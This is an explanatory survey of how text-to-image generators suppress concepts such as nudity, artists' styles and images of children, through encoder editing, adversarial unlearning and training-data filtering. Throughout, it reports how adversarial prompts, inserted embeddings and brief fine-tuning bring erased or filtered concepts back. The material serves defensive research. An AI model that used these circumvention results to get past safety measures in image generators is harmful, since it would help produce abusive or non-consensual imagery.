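In many newer transformers, it is hard to tell where the text encoder's contribution ends. *Diagnosing and Correcting Concept Omission in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers* (2026) explains that when text and image vectors share one sequence, the text vectors pick up information about the picture as it develops. The denoiser receives the encoder's original output at the start, but by the later blocks the denoiser has partly changed the "text" vectors. When Zarei and colleagues withheld a name from a late block in FLUX, they were replacing these modified vectors, not the encoder's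 original output.

*DifFRACT* (2026) traces information through the denoiser in more detail. It describes training transcoders to imitate the MLP layers of FLUX.1, which process each vector separately between rounds of attention. Transcoders are simpler networks that represent a layer's computation with features people can interpret. Researchers can then graph how these features affect one another and use the graph to choose which to change. One test concerned color priors, a model's tendency to give an object a particular color. Changing features chosen from the graph corrected the color more often than changing the target feature alone. It also destroyed the object less often than changing features that merely tended to be active together. The denoiser seems to build even a simple attribute from several interacting features, rather than copying it from one text vector.

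### Editing the text encoder

If the text encoder supplies the signal that calls up a concept, changing its weights should be a convenient way to suppress the concept. Basu and colleagues tried this in 2023 with a method called DiffQuickFix, which edits a single matrix in CLIP's first self-attention layer. For each prompt to be changed, $k_i$ is the activation that enters the matrix, and $v_i$ is the output that the original matrix gives for a replacement prompt. The new matrix $W$ minimizes

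$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert W k_i - v_i \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert W - W' \rVert_2^2 ,$$

where $W'$ is the original matrix. The first term makes the old prompt produce the replacement's output, and the second keeps the edit small. The problem has an exact solution that a computer finds in under a second. The same edit in any of the later self-attention layers did not work.

One of their edits updated a fact. Before the edit, "the President of the US" produced pictures of Donald Trump. Afterwards, the pictures' similarity to a caption naming Trump fell from 0.28 to 0.23, while their similarity to one naming Joe Biden rose from 0.22 to 0.29. The edit didn't change the U-Net, so the U-Net must already have been able to draw Biden, and the edit only changed which person the phrase produced.

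#### Safe-CLIP

*Safe-CLIP* (Poppi, Poppi and colleagues, 2023) changes how CLIP treats unsafe content, from nudity to violence. It starts with 165,000 sets of four items, each containing a safe image $v$, its caption $t$, and an unsafe image $v^*$ and caption $t^*$ that otherwise describe a similar scene. A language model rewrote the safe captions as unsafe ones, and an image generator illustrated the unsafe captions. Safe-CLIP's text encoder $\mathcal{T}$ and image encoder $\mathcal{V}$ start as copies of CLIP's. Frozen copies of the originals, $\mathcal{T}_0$ and $\mathcal{V}_0$, serve as reference points.

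Two of the four losses use the kind of contrastive objective that CLIP itself was trained with. For $N$ pairs of vectors $(a_i, b_i)$, it is

$$C(a,b) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{\cos(a_i,b_i)/s}}{\sum_{j} e^{\cos(a_j,b_i)/s}} + \log\frac{e^{\cos(a_i,b_i)/s}}{\sum_{j} e^{\cos(a_i,b_j)/s}}\right],$$

which is low when each vector is much closer to its partner than to the other vectors in the batch. The constant $s$ sets how sharply the loss distinguishes near from far. The four losses are then

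$$\begin{aligned}
L_1 &= C(\mathcal{T}(t^*), \mathcal{V}_0(v)) + C(\mathcal{V}(v^*), \mathcal{T}_0(t)),\\
L_2 &= -\tfrac{1}{N}\textstyle\sum_i \left[\cos(\mathcal{T}(t^*_i), \mathcal{T}_0(t_i)) + \cos(\mathcal{V}(v^*_i), \mathcal{V}_0(v_i))\right],\\
L_3 &= -\tfrac{1}{N}\textstyle\sum_i \left[\cos(\mathcal{T}(t_i), \mathcal{T}_0(t_i)) + \cos(\mathcal{V}(v_i), \mathcal{V}_0(v_i))\right],\\
L_4 &= C(\mathcal{T}(t), \mathcal{V}_0(v)) + C(\mathcal{V}(v), \mathcal{T}_0(t)),
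\end{aligned}$$

and training minimizes a weighted sum of them. $L_1$ moves an unsafe caption towards the safe image and an unsafe image towards the safe caption. As *SafeR-CLIP* (2025) explains, it also keeps them distinct from unrelated safe items, so an unsafe beach scene should end up near a safe beach scene and not near a kitchen. $L_2$ moves unsafe captions towards safe captions and unsafe images towards safe images. $L_3$ keeps safe items where they were, and $L_4$ keeps safe images and captions matched with each other.

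The denoiser plays no part in this training. It later receives roughly the vectors of a safe prompt and generates what it would have generated for that prompt. When Poppi and colleagues put the new text encoder, Safe-CLIP, into Stable Diffusion 1.4, the rate of inappropriate images fell from 35.7% to 22.2% on I2P, a collection of 4,703 user-written prompts that tend to produce such images. On test prompts made the same way as the training captions, it fell from 26.2% to 3.6%. The redirection evidently works better on prompts like those used to train it. Stable Diffusion 1.4's denoiser can generate nudity, so these figures don't show how much Safe-CLIP would add to a generator trained on filtered images.

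Poppi and colleagues also tested an encoder whose training data had been cleaned. They gave each encoder unsafe captions and had it pick the best match from a pool of nude pictures and 10,000 other images from the web. The original CLIP picked a nude picture 57.1% of the time, and a CLIP model trained on DataComp, a web collection cleaned of unsafe content, did so 55.6% of the time. Safe-CLIP did so 8.4% of the time. The test measured recognition rather than image generation, and the cleaning may have missed a good deal of unsafe content. Still, the result suggests that applying an ordinary data filter to the text encoder as well might not stop it from recognizing the concept.

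In *Hyperbolic Safety-Aware Vision-Language Models*, Poppi, Kasarla and colleagues (2025) argue that redirection makes the encoder less able to tell safe content from unsafe, a drawback for other uses of CLIP. Their alternative puts unsafe concepts in a separate region, from which a search can retrieve them or move to a safe substitute. This preserves the encoder's ability to recognize unsafe concepts while controlling what users can do with it.

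#### AdvUnlearn

Suppressing a concept for ordinary prompts is easier than suppressing it for prompts that someone has designed to bring it back. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, therefore attacked their generator throughout training. Their method, AdvUnlearn, builds on an older one called ESD, which teaches the generator to respond to a forbidden prompt $c$ with the noise estimate

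$$\epsilon_0(z_t) - \eta\left[\epsilon_0(z_t, c) - \epsilon_0(z_t)\right].$$

Here $\epsilon_0$ is the original generator's estimate, with or without the prompt, and $\eta$ sets the strength. This reverses classifier-free guidance, pushing the picture away from the prompt.

AdvUnlearn alternates between attack and defense. The attack takes 30 small steps to find an altered prompt $c^*$ that makes the current generator behave as the original did for the forbidden prompt. The defense then adjusts the weights $\theta$ to lower

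$$\ell_{\text{ESD}}(\theta, c^*) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{\tilde c}\left[\lVert \epsilon_\theta(z_t, \tilde c) - \epsilon_0(z_t, \tilde c) \rVert_2^2\right].$$

The first term applies ESD to the prompt that the attack found. The second penalizes changes in how the generator responds to harmless prompts $\tilde c$, drawn from a list of 243 phrases such as "a photo of" an ordinary object.

Zhang and colleagues compared editing the U-Net with editing the text encoder. They measured how often an attack could still produce nudity, and picture quality by Fréchet inception distance (FID), where lower is better. Attacks on the unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.4 succeeded 100% of the time, and its FID was 16.7. Plain ESD on the U-Net lowered the success rate to 73.2%, with an FID of 18.2. On the text encoder, ESD lowered the rate to 3.5% but badly damaged the pictures, raising the FID to 59.1. AdvUnlearn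 lowered the rate to 64.8% on the U-Net (FID 19.9) and 21.1% on the text encoder (FID 19.3). When they used AdvUnlearn to remove Van Gogh's style from the text encoder, attacks succeeded 2% of the time and the FID was 17.0.

They chose the encoder partly because Basu and colleagues had found a single causal state there, but their results only partly fit that finding. Editing the first layer was enough for objects and styles. It did not protect adequately against nudity, for which protection improved as they edited more layers. An attacker who searches for unusual wordings may reach a concept without relying on its usual name.

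The edited encoder also worked in other generators without further training. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, a close relative of the model it was trained with, the attack success rate fell from 95.7% to 16.2%. It fell less in two customized generators, from 90.1% to 61.3% in DreamShaper and from 83.1% to 43.0% in Protogen, and the FID rose by about four points in each. The encoder was the same in all three generators, so the differences must come from how the denoisers respond to it. This suggests that the encoder alone does not determine whether nudity can appear.

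#### Clipout and Distorting Embedding Space

Two methods published at the NeurIPS conference in 2025 need less training. Liu and Mu, in *Removing Concepts from Text-to-Image Models with Only Negative Samples*, describe Clipout, which needs only the name of the concept. It takes the concept's vector $z$ and makes $N$ copies, setting a random selection of the numbers in each to zero. It then trains the encoder to make these copies unlike each other by minimizing

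$$\ell = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{\,\text{sim}(z \odot m_i,\; z \odot m_j)/s} - \frac{1}{s}.$$

Each $m_i$ is a list of zeros and ones that selects which numbers to keep, and sim measures similarity. Two partial copies of a meaningful vector would normally resemble each other. Making them dissimilar destroys the vector's meaning without replacing it with another concept.

Liu and Mu tested Clipout by training a generator to produce a new person's face under the made-up name "sks" and then removing it. One of their training methods was DreamBooth, which trains the generator further on a few photographs. After Clipout, a face detector found no face in 94% of pictures for "a photo of sks person", up from 6%. Similarity to the real person fell from 0.66 to 0.33, about the same as for pictures of "a female person" (0.31), which still matched their prompt as well as before.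 DreamBooth usually changes the denoiser's weights. If it did so here, the denoiser still contained whatever it had learned about the face, because Clipout changes only the encoder.

Ahn and Jung, in *Mitigating Sexual Content Generation via Embedding Distortion in Text-conditioned Diffusion Models*, propose Distorting Embedding Space (DES). Safe-CLIP moves an unsafe prompt to a safe version of the same scene, whereas DES moves it as far away as possible. For each unsafe prompt, it finds the safe prompt with the least similar vector, $s^*$. It then subtracts some of the direction of $n$, the vector for "nudity", to get a target $g = s^* - \alpha\, n/\lVert n \rVert$. Training minimizes

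$$L = \lambda L_s + (1-\lambda)\left(L_u + L_n\right), \quad L_u = 1 - \cos(\tilde u, g), \quad L_n = 1 - \cos(\tilde n, e_0),$$

averaged over the training prompts. A tilde marks a vector from the encoder in training, $\tilde u$ is the vector for the unsafe prompt, and $e_0$ is the vector for an empty prompt. $L_u$ moves unsafe prompts to their targets, and $L_n$ makes the word "nudity" mean nothing. $L_s$ keeps safe prompts near their original vectors, and holds those least related to nudity most firmly. Training takes 90 seconds.

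Ahn and Jung compared DES with several other methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5. The table also includes two that change the U-Net, ESD and SalUn. SalUn retrains the weights most closely tied to the concept. The second column gives the number of body parts that a nudity detector found in pictures generated from I2P prompts. The third gives the average success rate of prompts written to get past defenses, and the fourth gives the same rate for attacks by someone with full access to the model.

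| Method and part changed | Body parts found | Adversarial prompts | Full-access attacks | FID (lower is better) | Match with prompt (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 851 | 78.0% | 75.7% | 16.6 | 26.5 |
| Safe-CLIP, encoder | 404 | 37.3% | 41.2% | 17.5 | 25.7 |
| AdvUnlearn, encoder | 27 | 1.4% | 7.2% | 18.9 | 23.8 |
| DES, encoder | 16 | 0.5% | 6.5% | 15.4 | 25.5 |
| ESD, U-Net | 105 | 15.4% | 28.3% | 17.8 | 25.3 |
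| SalUn, U-Net | 21 | 3.0% | 9.0% | 21.1 | 24.8 |

DES suppressed nudity most and improved the FID, but its images matched their prompts slightly less well than the unmodified generator's. It also worked on FLUX.1, which has more than one text encoder. After Ahn and Jung trained each encoder separately, the average success rate of adversarial prompts fell from 56.4% to 8.9%.

These results make a good case for editing the encoder, which is quick and does relatively little harm to other pictures. They are weaker evidence that the encoder is where nudity is stored, because SalUn did not change the encoder and came close to AdvUnlearn on all three measures of suppression, though it somewhat reduced picture quality. Pham, Marshall and colleagues, in *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods for Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2024), found that supposedly erased concepts often survive elsewhere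 in a model. Zhang and colleagues saw signs of this with AdvUnlearn. Attacks that could insert a vector instead of choosing words produced nudity 39% of the time and Van Gogh's style 28% of the time, so the denoiser could evidently still draw both.

### Replacing the encoder in Stable Diffusion 2.0

Stable Diffusion 2.0 offers a less controlled comparison, because Stability AI changed the encoder for its own reasons. When Greg Rutkowski's name stopped working in prompts, Mostaque blamed the switch from OpenAI's CLIP to OpenCLIP and denied that the company had removed artists' work. According to The Decoder, he added that users who wanted the artists would have to train them back in. Willison (2022), in *Stable Diffusion 2.0 and the Importance of Negative Prompts for Good Results*, also blamed the new encoder.

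The change of encoder should matter more if the denoiser was trained on few captioned pictures by Rutkowski, because with enough of them it could learn his style from any distinct vector. OpenAI's encoder may have been trained on many, and could have placed his name close to phrases like "epic fantasy painting", letting the denoiser draw on its many other pictures of that kind. The encoder would then have supplied a link between the name and the genre that the denoiser could hardly have learned from its own data. This conjecture is hard to check because, as Mostaque pointed out, nobody outside OpenAI knew what its dataset contained.

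Stability AI had also changed the image data by filtering it for nudity. The model card that Microsoft hosts gives the filter's threshold as a "p_unsafe" score of 0.1 and describes it as conservative. According to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022), the filter greatly reduced the number of people in the dataset and wrongly removed some harmless pictures. Some of these could well have been paintings of people, in which case the filter would have unintentionally made the model worse at imitating certain artists' styles.

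Version 2.1, released that December, kept the same encoder, which helps to separate the two explanations. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2-1-base Model Card* describes 220,000 further training steps with the threshold relaxed to 0.98. Stability AI reported that the new version was much better at various art styles and that many old prompts worked again. The encoder therefore can't have been the only reason for the poor results in 2.0. But the announcement gave no results for artists' names, and the extra training may have contributed to the improvement along with the extra pictures.

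A proper test of the encoder's effect would train two denoisers on the same images in the same way, one with OpenAI's encoder and one with OpenCLIP. Swapping OpenAI's encoder into the finished Stable Diffusion 2.0 would not isolate that effect, because the model's denoiser learned to work with OpenCLIP's vectors. AdvUnlearn avoids this problem by starting from the generator's own encoder and keeping most of its vectors close to their original values.

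### Access to a concept and the source of its form

The toy generator from the previous section shows why control over a concept does not reveal where its visual form is stored. It turned the encoder's vector for "zebra", (0.8, 0, 0.6, 0), into the picture (0.8, 0.3, 0.75), a striped horse with a trace of cloth.

We can imitate causal tracing by replacing the vector with noise, say (0.1, 0.7, 0, 0.7). The picture becomes (0.1, 0.7, 0), which is mostly plain cloth. Restoring only the third number to 0.6 gives (0.1, 1, 0.75), which brings back all of the striping. Tracing would therefore identify that number in the encoder's output as the causal state for stripes.

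Editing the text encoder so that it gives "zebra" the vector for "horse" removes the stripes from the generated images. Replacing the encoder with one that differs only in placing "zebra" between "horse" and "plain cloth" also removes them.

The weights that stand in for the denoiser are the same in all three cases, so feeding in the original vector still produces the striped horse. Tracing finds a signal that is sufficient to produce the stripes, editing blocks that signal, and replacement swaps in an encoder that never sends it.

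Real encoders may contribute more to a concept's appearance than this one, because CLIP learned from pictures as well as text. To measure what the denoiser contributes, researchers need to keep the encoder fixed and change the pictures the denoiser trains on.

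## What filtering the generator's training images achieves

Creţu and colleagues trained denoisers in pairs, one on a full collection of captioned images and the other on the same collection with all detected images of children removed. All the denoisers used the same frozen text encoder and autoencoder. The researchers were testing a safeguard against child sexual abuse material (CSAM) that often comes up in policy discussions, as Koltermann (2026) notes in *Dataset Filtering Provides Only Limited Protection Against CSAM Generation in Text-to-Image Models*.

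US law defines CSAM as a depiction of sexually explicit conduct involving someone under 18. Removing only the illegal images from a training set is not enough, because the set may still contain sexual content and children in separate images, and a generator might combine the two. The nonprofits Thorn and All Tech Is Human recommend removing children from any training set that includes adult sexual content, and OpenAI, Meta and Google have pledged to follow their recommendations. Nobody had tested whether removing images of children works.

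Creţu and colleagues filtered out images of children rather than sexual content because "sexually explicit conduct" is hard to define precisely enough for a filter. They counted any depiction of a person under 18 as an image of a child, including paintings, digital art and pictures of only part of a body, since a generator could take a shape from a sculpture and realistic texture from photographs. Removing all people would have been safer, and OpenAI did this for one version of its GLIDE model. But a generator that can't draw people is much less useful.

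### Finding the images to remove

The researchers used CC3M, which has 2.3 million web images with cleaned-up captions, and LAION-Face, which has 34.3 million images that each contain a detectable face, with mostly unedited web captions. Labeling either collection by hand would have cost too much, so they compared more than 20 automatic detectors on samples that people had labeled.

The best detector found 93.9% of the images of children in a CC3M sample of 10,000 pictures of people. It combined a vision-language model, which was given the image and its caption, with a search of the caption for 556 words and phrases that can refer to children. The best detector that used only images found 87.9%, and the best that used only captions found 58.8%.

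The winning detector had high recall, but it also flagged 35% of the images without children, partly because its word search matched letters inside other words ("brat" is in "celebration"). About two-thirds of the images it flagged showed no child. A slightly better detector existed for LAION-Face, but running it on the whole collection would have taken an estimated 11,920 days and cost an estimated $23,400, so the researchers used the CC3M detector there too. It found 87.3% of the children.

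They estimated how many images of children remained in CC3M by multiplying the size of the collection by the share of images with people, the share of those that show a child, and the share of children the detector misses:

$$2{,}267{,}817 \times 0.419 \times 0.169 \times (1 - 0.939) \approx 9{,}800.$$

The filter discarded 27% of CC3M and reduced the share of images showing children from about 7% to about 0.6%. By the same calculation, filtering LAION-Face leaves about 519,000 images of children and reduces their share from 12% to 2%.

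### A security game

To say how much protection a filter gives, Creţu and colleagues borrowed a device from cryptography, a game between an attacker and the developer. The attacker chooses a way $T$ of modifying the generator $M$ (or leaves it alone), a way of choosing prompts $P$ and a way of choosing the starting noise $Z$. Each round has four steps:

1. Modify the generator to get $M' = T(M)$.
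2. Draw a prompt and starting noise $(p, z)$ from $(P, Z)$.
3. Generate the image $x = M'(p, z)$.
4. Compare the image's label $L(x)$ with the label $\bar{l}$ that the attacker wants. The attacker wins if they match.

The labels can cover more than whether an image shows the concept. An attacker may also care about realism, apparent age or likeness to a particular person, and the developer can include each of these in $L$.

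If a single query succeeds with probability $r$, then $n$ independent queries produce at least one success with probability $1-(1-r)^n$. The number of queries needed to succeed with probability $\alpha$ is therefore

$$Q_\alpha = \min\{n : 1-(1-r)^n \ge \alpha\} = \left\lceil \frac{\ln(1-\alpha)}{\ln(1-r)} \right\rceil .$$

If $r = 0.23$ and $\alpha = 0.95$, the fraction is $\ln 0.05 / \ln 0.77 = 11.5$, so the attacker needs 12 queries. The chance of success is 94.4% with 11 queries and 95.7% with 12.

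A developer can then require that $t_1 + t_2\,Q_\alpha \ge t_{\max}$, where $t_1$ is the time needed to modify the generator, $t_2$ is the time needed to generate and check one image, and $t_{\max}$ is a period long enough to deter the attacker. Creţu and colleagues suggest 20 years as an example. If each image took ten seconds, 20 years would allow 63 million queries, and $r$ would have to be below about one in 21 million. For small $r$, $Q_{0.95}$ is close to $3/r$, so if a filter makes success ten times rarer, the attacker needs only ten times as many queries.

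The requirement applies to one attacker at a time. Nobody can prove a generator secure, because that would mean checking every possible prompt, starting noise and modification.

### What the filtered generators drew

Testing this on CSAM would be illegal and unethical, so the researchers used a harmless substitute, a child wearing glasses. Glasses stand in for the second concept, which stays in the training data. The researchers chose them because they too can change how easily a person is recognized as a child.

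Each pair of denoisers started from the same weights and trained with the same settings, data order and random noise. As a result, the filtered and unfiltered generators often produced nearly the same picture from the same prompt, with the same background, clothing and hand position, but the person looked older in the filtered generator's picture.

The researchers recruited 1,135 people online to judge the images, and about five people rated each one. Raters gave their confidence that an image showed a child wearing glasses on a scale from −3 to 3, and any positive rating counted as a success. The table gives the number of queries needed for a 95% chance of success and the average age that raters perceived in the successful images.

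| Generator and attack | Queries, CC3M | Queries, LAION-Face | Age, CC3M | Age, LAION-Face |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, prepared list of prompts | Baseline | Baseline | 7.6 | 7.4 |
| Filtered, prepared list of prompts | 12 | 9 | 15.0 | 15.4 |
| Filtered, prompts from an automated search | 9 | 7 | 14.6 | 13.9 |
| Filtered, then trained further on images of children | Baseline + 1 | Same as baseline | 11.3 | 9.9 |

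Filtering made the task harder. With the prepared prompts, raters' confidence fell by 2.4 points on CC3M and 2.1 on LAION-Face, after adjusting for image style and quality. But this is no real obstacle to an attacker who needs a dozen attempts that each take seconds.

The change in age is arguably the larger effect. After the same kind of adjustment, the people in successful images looked 7.9 years older on CC3M and 7.3 on LAION-Face, and about 6.5 years older when an automated search chose the prompts. A typical success showed a child of seven or eight on an unfiltered generator and a teenager of about 15 on a filtered one. Many of the images from filtered generators must lie close to the boundary of 18, where raters disagree. Because the success rate averages over individual ratings, an image that one rater in five took for a child counts as a fifth of a success. Twelve queries are therefore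 enough for one positive rating, but an attacker who wanted an unmistakable young child would presumably need more.

Creţu and colleagues take the lower numbers for LAION-Face as a sign that filtering would do even less for commercial generators, which train on billions of images. That may be right, but LAION-Face differs from CC3M in more than size. Every LAION-Face image contains a face, and the detector missed 13% of the children there, twice the share it missed in CC3M.

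Further training undid most of the protection. After brief training on ordinary images of children, the filtered generator needed no more queries than the unfiltered generator on LAION-Face, and one more on CC3M. The people in its images still looked older than those from the unfiltered generator, by 2.6 years on CC3M and 3.3 years on LAION-Face.

The researchers also tried personalization, which teaches a generator what a specific person looks like. They found no significant difference between filtered and unfiltered generators in whether the image showed a child wearing glasses or looked like the right child. The test was small, with three children and five raters from the team, so it could have missed a modest effect.

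### Damage to related concepts

Filtering out images of children also removes whatever else those images show. On LAION-Face, the prompt "playground" stopped working well after filtering, and raters' confidence that they were looking at a playground fell by 2.3 points. It did not fall significantly on CC3M, probably because 58% of CC3M images have no people in them, so many images of empty playgrounds remained, whereas LAION-Face has only pictures with faces, and the faces at a playground mostly belong to children.

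On CC3M, "mother" became easier to draw, perhaps because mothers now appeared in simpler pictures without children. But the mothers looked 12.5 years older on CC3M and 8.8 years older on LAION-Face. On LAION-Face, mothers and women in general were also more likely to appear as paintings or dolls than as photographs.

These changes could have come from the detector's false alarms, which removed many harmless images. To test this, the researchers trained another pair of generators on data filtered with more precise detectors. With LAION-Face, generated mothers no longer looked significantly older, and generated women no longer looked more like artwork. With CC3M, though, results for "playground" now got significantly worse, so some of the damage evidently comes from removing images of children, not just from false alarms.

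A developer could easily overlook filtering's effect on related concepts, such as playgrounds and mothers. In the researchers' tests, filtering significantly changed a standard measure of image quality in only two of eight comparisons. That measure compares generated pictures with real ones over thousands of varied captions. Larger training sets would leave more pictures of playgrounds after filtering, but if a filter removes young mothers more often than older ones, the remaining pictures of mothers will be skewed towards older women at any scale.

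### A character that no component had seen

The main experiment can't show what a perfect filter would do, because thousands of children remained in the data. Creţu and colleagues simulated a perfect filter by choosing a concept that did not exist when the generator was trained. Sprigatito, a green cat-like Pokémon, appeared in November 2022, too late for Stable Diffusion 1.4. They prompted the generator with its name and with 20 descriptions of it, five times each, and never got a picture of Sprigatito. After they fine-tuned the denoiser on 200 pictures of the character, the generator could draw Sprigatito, even wearing glasses.

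This case excludes the concept more completely than filtering the denoiser's data would, because the text encoder, CLIP, dates from 2021 and was not trained on the character either. The failed prompts therefore don't show whether a concept stays out when the encoder has already learned it. A particular cartoon design is also harder to approximate from other images than a broad category. A denoiser might approximate a child from its many pictures of young adults, but it has no training images from which it could piece together Sprigatito's exact face.

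The name itself could have helped, since "gatito" is Spanish for "little cat" and the encoder may have placed "Sprigatito" near other cats. The researchers therefore repeated the fine-tuning with the letters shuffled into "Gtriiaostp". Fine-tuning only the denoiser still brought the character back under this name. The generator could place it in a forest, for example, but could not consistently put glasses on it. Fine-tuning the text encoder as well solved this problem, with 85 of 100 images showing the character in glasses under the shuffled name, compared with 87 under the real one.

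So the denoiser can learn to attach a new form to an almost meaningless vector, as expected from how it learns any captioned concept. Combining that form with something else seems to require more from the encoder, at least when the addition changes the character itself. Glasses have to fit on the character's face, whereas a forest only has to go behind it. The encoder's vectors for the whole phrase may not be much use unless it represents "Gtriiaostp" as the kind of thing that wears glasses. This fits Spingarn and colleagues' finding that Stable Diffusion's older U-Net denoisers depend heavily on the information the encoder adds about how a prompt's words relate.

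However, the evidence is thin because it comes from one character and one shuffled name, and only one team member labeled the images. Fine-tuning a second component also means adjusting more weights, and adjusting more weights in the denoiser might have worked equally well. If the explanation is right, a filtered concept is easier to restore when the encoder already represents it. An encoder without that knowledge would not stop someone who has the weights, because they can retrain the encoder too.

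*Opt-In Art* (2024) describes another concept that came back after thorough filtering, this time because the researchers restored it deliberately. They trained a generator only on photographs, with no paintings or drawings, and then adapted it to an artist's style with a small set of examples the artist had agreed to share. In user studies and automatic tests, it imitated styles about as well as generators trained on huge amounts of art. This result is good news for artists who want control over who learns their style, but it is a problem for developers who want to keep a concept out of an open model. Even harmless fine-tuning can weaken a filter's effect. Friedrich and colleagues found that training on an entirely safe set of attractive pictures raised the rate of unsafe output in every generator they tested.

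### How many images are enough

A filter that misses a few images may still work if the generator can't learn the concept from so few. Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2025), in *How Many Images Does It Take?*, estimated how many are enough for a person's face or an artist's style. They define the imitation threshold of a concept $j$ as

$$\min\{k : \mathbb{I}^j(M^j_k(p^j)) = 1\},$$

where $M^j_k$ is a generator trained on exactly $k$ images of the concept, $p^j$ is a prompt that names it, and $\mathbb{I}^j$ equals 1 if the concept is recognizable in the result.

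Measuring this directly means training new generators with different values of $k$. Even an efficient search, which would train only on the order of $\log k$ generators, would cost an estimated $10 million for a concept with 100,000 images. Verma and colleagues instead compared many concepts within one finished generator. They searched the training captions for 400 names in each of four groups, then used a classifier to find the images that showed the person or style, which only about 60% did. They generated 1,000 pictures per name and scored their similarity to the real ones. Finally, they sorted the names by number of training images and used a statistical method to find the point where the scores jump.

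| Generator | Celebrities | Politicians | Classical artists | Modern artists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent diffusion model (LAION-400M) | 626 | 449 | 416 | 412 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.1 | 399 | 284 | 304 | 208 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 371 | 302 | 302 | 212 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 617 | 385 | 330 | 292 |

A few hundred images of a concept are usually enough for a generator to learn it. Verma and colleagues checked this by fine-tuning a generator on concepts it had never seen, and it needed about 250 images of each. The method assumes that all images of a concept are equally useful, which is not quite true. The generator needs fewer images of politicians than of celebrities, probably because politicians are alone in about twice as many of their pictures, which makes it easier for the denoiser to match the face to the name.

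#### Do text encoders explain the differences?

Verma and colleagues suspect that Stable Diffusion 2.1 has higher thresholds than 1.5 because of its text encoder. An earlier version of their study, *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?* (2024), explains that Stable Diffusion 1.1 to 1.5 all use OpenAI's CLIP and have almost identical thresholds for politicians, whereas 2.1 uses OpenCLIP. But 1.1 to 1.5 also share their architecture and main training data, so the encoder may not be why their thresholds match. The researchers did not test their hypothesis by swapping encoders.

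The nudity filter used for Stable Diffusion 2 is another possible explanation. Verma and colleagues describe the training set of 2.1 simply as LAION-5B, but Stability AI had filtered that collection. By the company's own account, the first, strict filter removed many pictures of people. If the counts include images that the filter removed, they overstate how many images the denoiser trained on, which makes the threshold look too high. Such an error would roughly fit the gap in thresholds between 1.5 and 2.1, which is largest for celebrities and smallest for classical artists, though the threshold for modern artists rose too.

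The case of one actor is better evidence of what the encoder does. Thandiwe Newton appears under that spelling in only 172 training images, well below the threshold, yet Stable Diffusion drew her recognizably. Her imitation score was 0.26, while celebrities with similar counts scored between 0.01 and 0.04. Another 12,177 images had captions with the spelling "Thandie Newton". The encoder gives the two names very similar vectors, with a cosine similarity of 0.96, so what the denoiser had learned from images captioned with one name was available under the other. The encoder supplied only this connection between the names. A filter that removed only captions with one spelling would have achieved very little.

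#### What this means for a detector

The 9,800 images of children left in CC3M are far more than a few hundred. To leave fewer than 300, a detector would have to find 99.8% of the images of children, even in this fairly small collection. If 7% of the 2.3 billion captioned images used for Stable Diffusion 1 show children, the detector could miss at most about two in every million images of children.

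These figures are only a rough guide. The thresholds are for individual faces and styles, and "child" is a much broader category. A generator might need more examples because children vary so much, or fewer because they have so much in common with adults. The thresholds also come from generators trained on hundreds of millions or billions of images, and the same number of examples might have a different effect in a smaller collection.

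### What the added difficulty is worth

The best argument for filtering is that a perfectly filtered denoiser never learns to draw the concept, so no one can recover that ability later. Concept erasure can leave the ability in place, which is why Zhang and colleagues could bring nudity back by inserting their own vectors. Sprigatito never appeared until someone supplied pictures, and in Verma and colleagues' study, people with no images in the training data had imitation scores close to zero.

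Neither result is a strong test of this argument. Creţu and colleagues tried the character's name and some descriptions, but not the kind of search that Zhang and colleagues used against erased generators. Many of the people with no training images became known only recently, so CLIP had probably not learned their names either. The argument also applies only in part to the filtered generators in the main experiment, whose training images still included thousands of children.

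How much filtering helps depends mostly on who has the weights. Creţu and colleagues conclude that it gives limited protection when a company keeps them private and none when it releases them. The conclusion about private weights follows from the query counts, although a company can also check prompts and outputs and close the accounts of people who keep trying. Filtering might help more when combined with these measures, but Creţu and colleagues did not test that. Offenders can open several accounts, so even the combination may not hold them back for long. Some companies also let customers fine-tune models whose weights are private, which makes the easier method available again.

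"None" is a slight overstatement, since fine-tuned generators still drew somewhat older people. But under the researchers' standard for an open model, restoring the concept should take about as much effort as training a new generator, and in their tests it took less than an hour.

All of these numbers are somewhat uncertain because they come from tests on a substitute concept. Glasses are a small addition to a face, while CSAM is visually more complex, so a filtered generator might be less able to compose it than the tests suggest. The tests also leave out body poses and images without faces. No one can lawfully check how closely the substitute matches CSAM.

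The experiment also does not show how the filtered generators could still draw children. They may have learned from images the detector missed. If those were mostly of older teenagers, who are presumably the hardest to tell from adults, this would explain why the people in the pictures looked about 15. Alternatively, the frozen encoder may have placed words for children near words for young adults, so the denoiser drew the youngest people it had learned to draw. All the generators used the same encoder and no filter was perfect, so the results fit either explanation.

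## How a filtered concept can return through the unfiltered parts

A frozen text encoder affects a picture only through the vectors it passes to the denoiser. Other unfiltered models can also correct a picture while the denoiser is generating it, shape the denoiser's weights during training, or supply the captions and images it trains on. A concept may also return without any unfiltered model, because the denoiser can assemble it from harmless parts.

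### A recognizer that steers the drawing

In 2021 OpenAI worried that its GLIDE model would make disinformation and deepfakes easier to produce, so it released only a smaller version, GLIDE (filtered). It removed images of people, violent images and two hate symbols from that version's training data (Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues, 2021, *GLIDE*). To find people, it used a simple classifier on CLIP's image vectors, and the classifier missed nobody in a test batch of 1,024 images. GLIDE learned its text encoder together with its denoiser and worked on pixels, without an autoencoder, so it had no frozen component that could reintroduce people.

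The team tried adversarial prompts on GLIDE (filtered) and never got a recognizable human. They then put it into a public program by Katherine Crowson that uses CLIP to guide a diffusion model. At each step, the denoiser estimates the average $\mu_\theta(x_t|c)$ of the possible next, slightly cleaner pictures. Guidance in its basic form shifts that estimate:

$$\hat\mu_\theta(x_t|c) = \mu_\theta(x_t|c) + s\,\Sigma_\theta(x_t|c)\,\nabla_{x_t}\big(f(x_t)\cdot g(c)\big).$$

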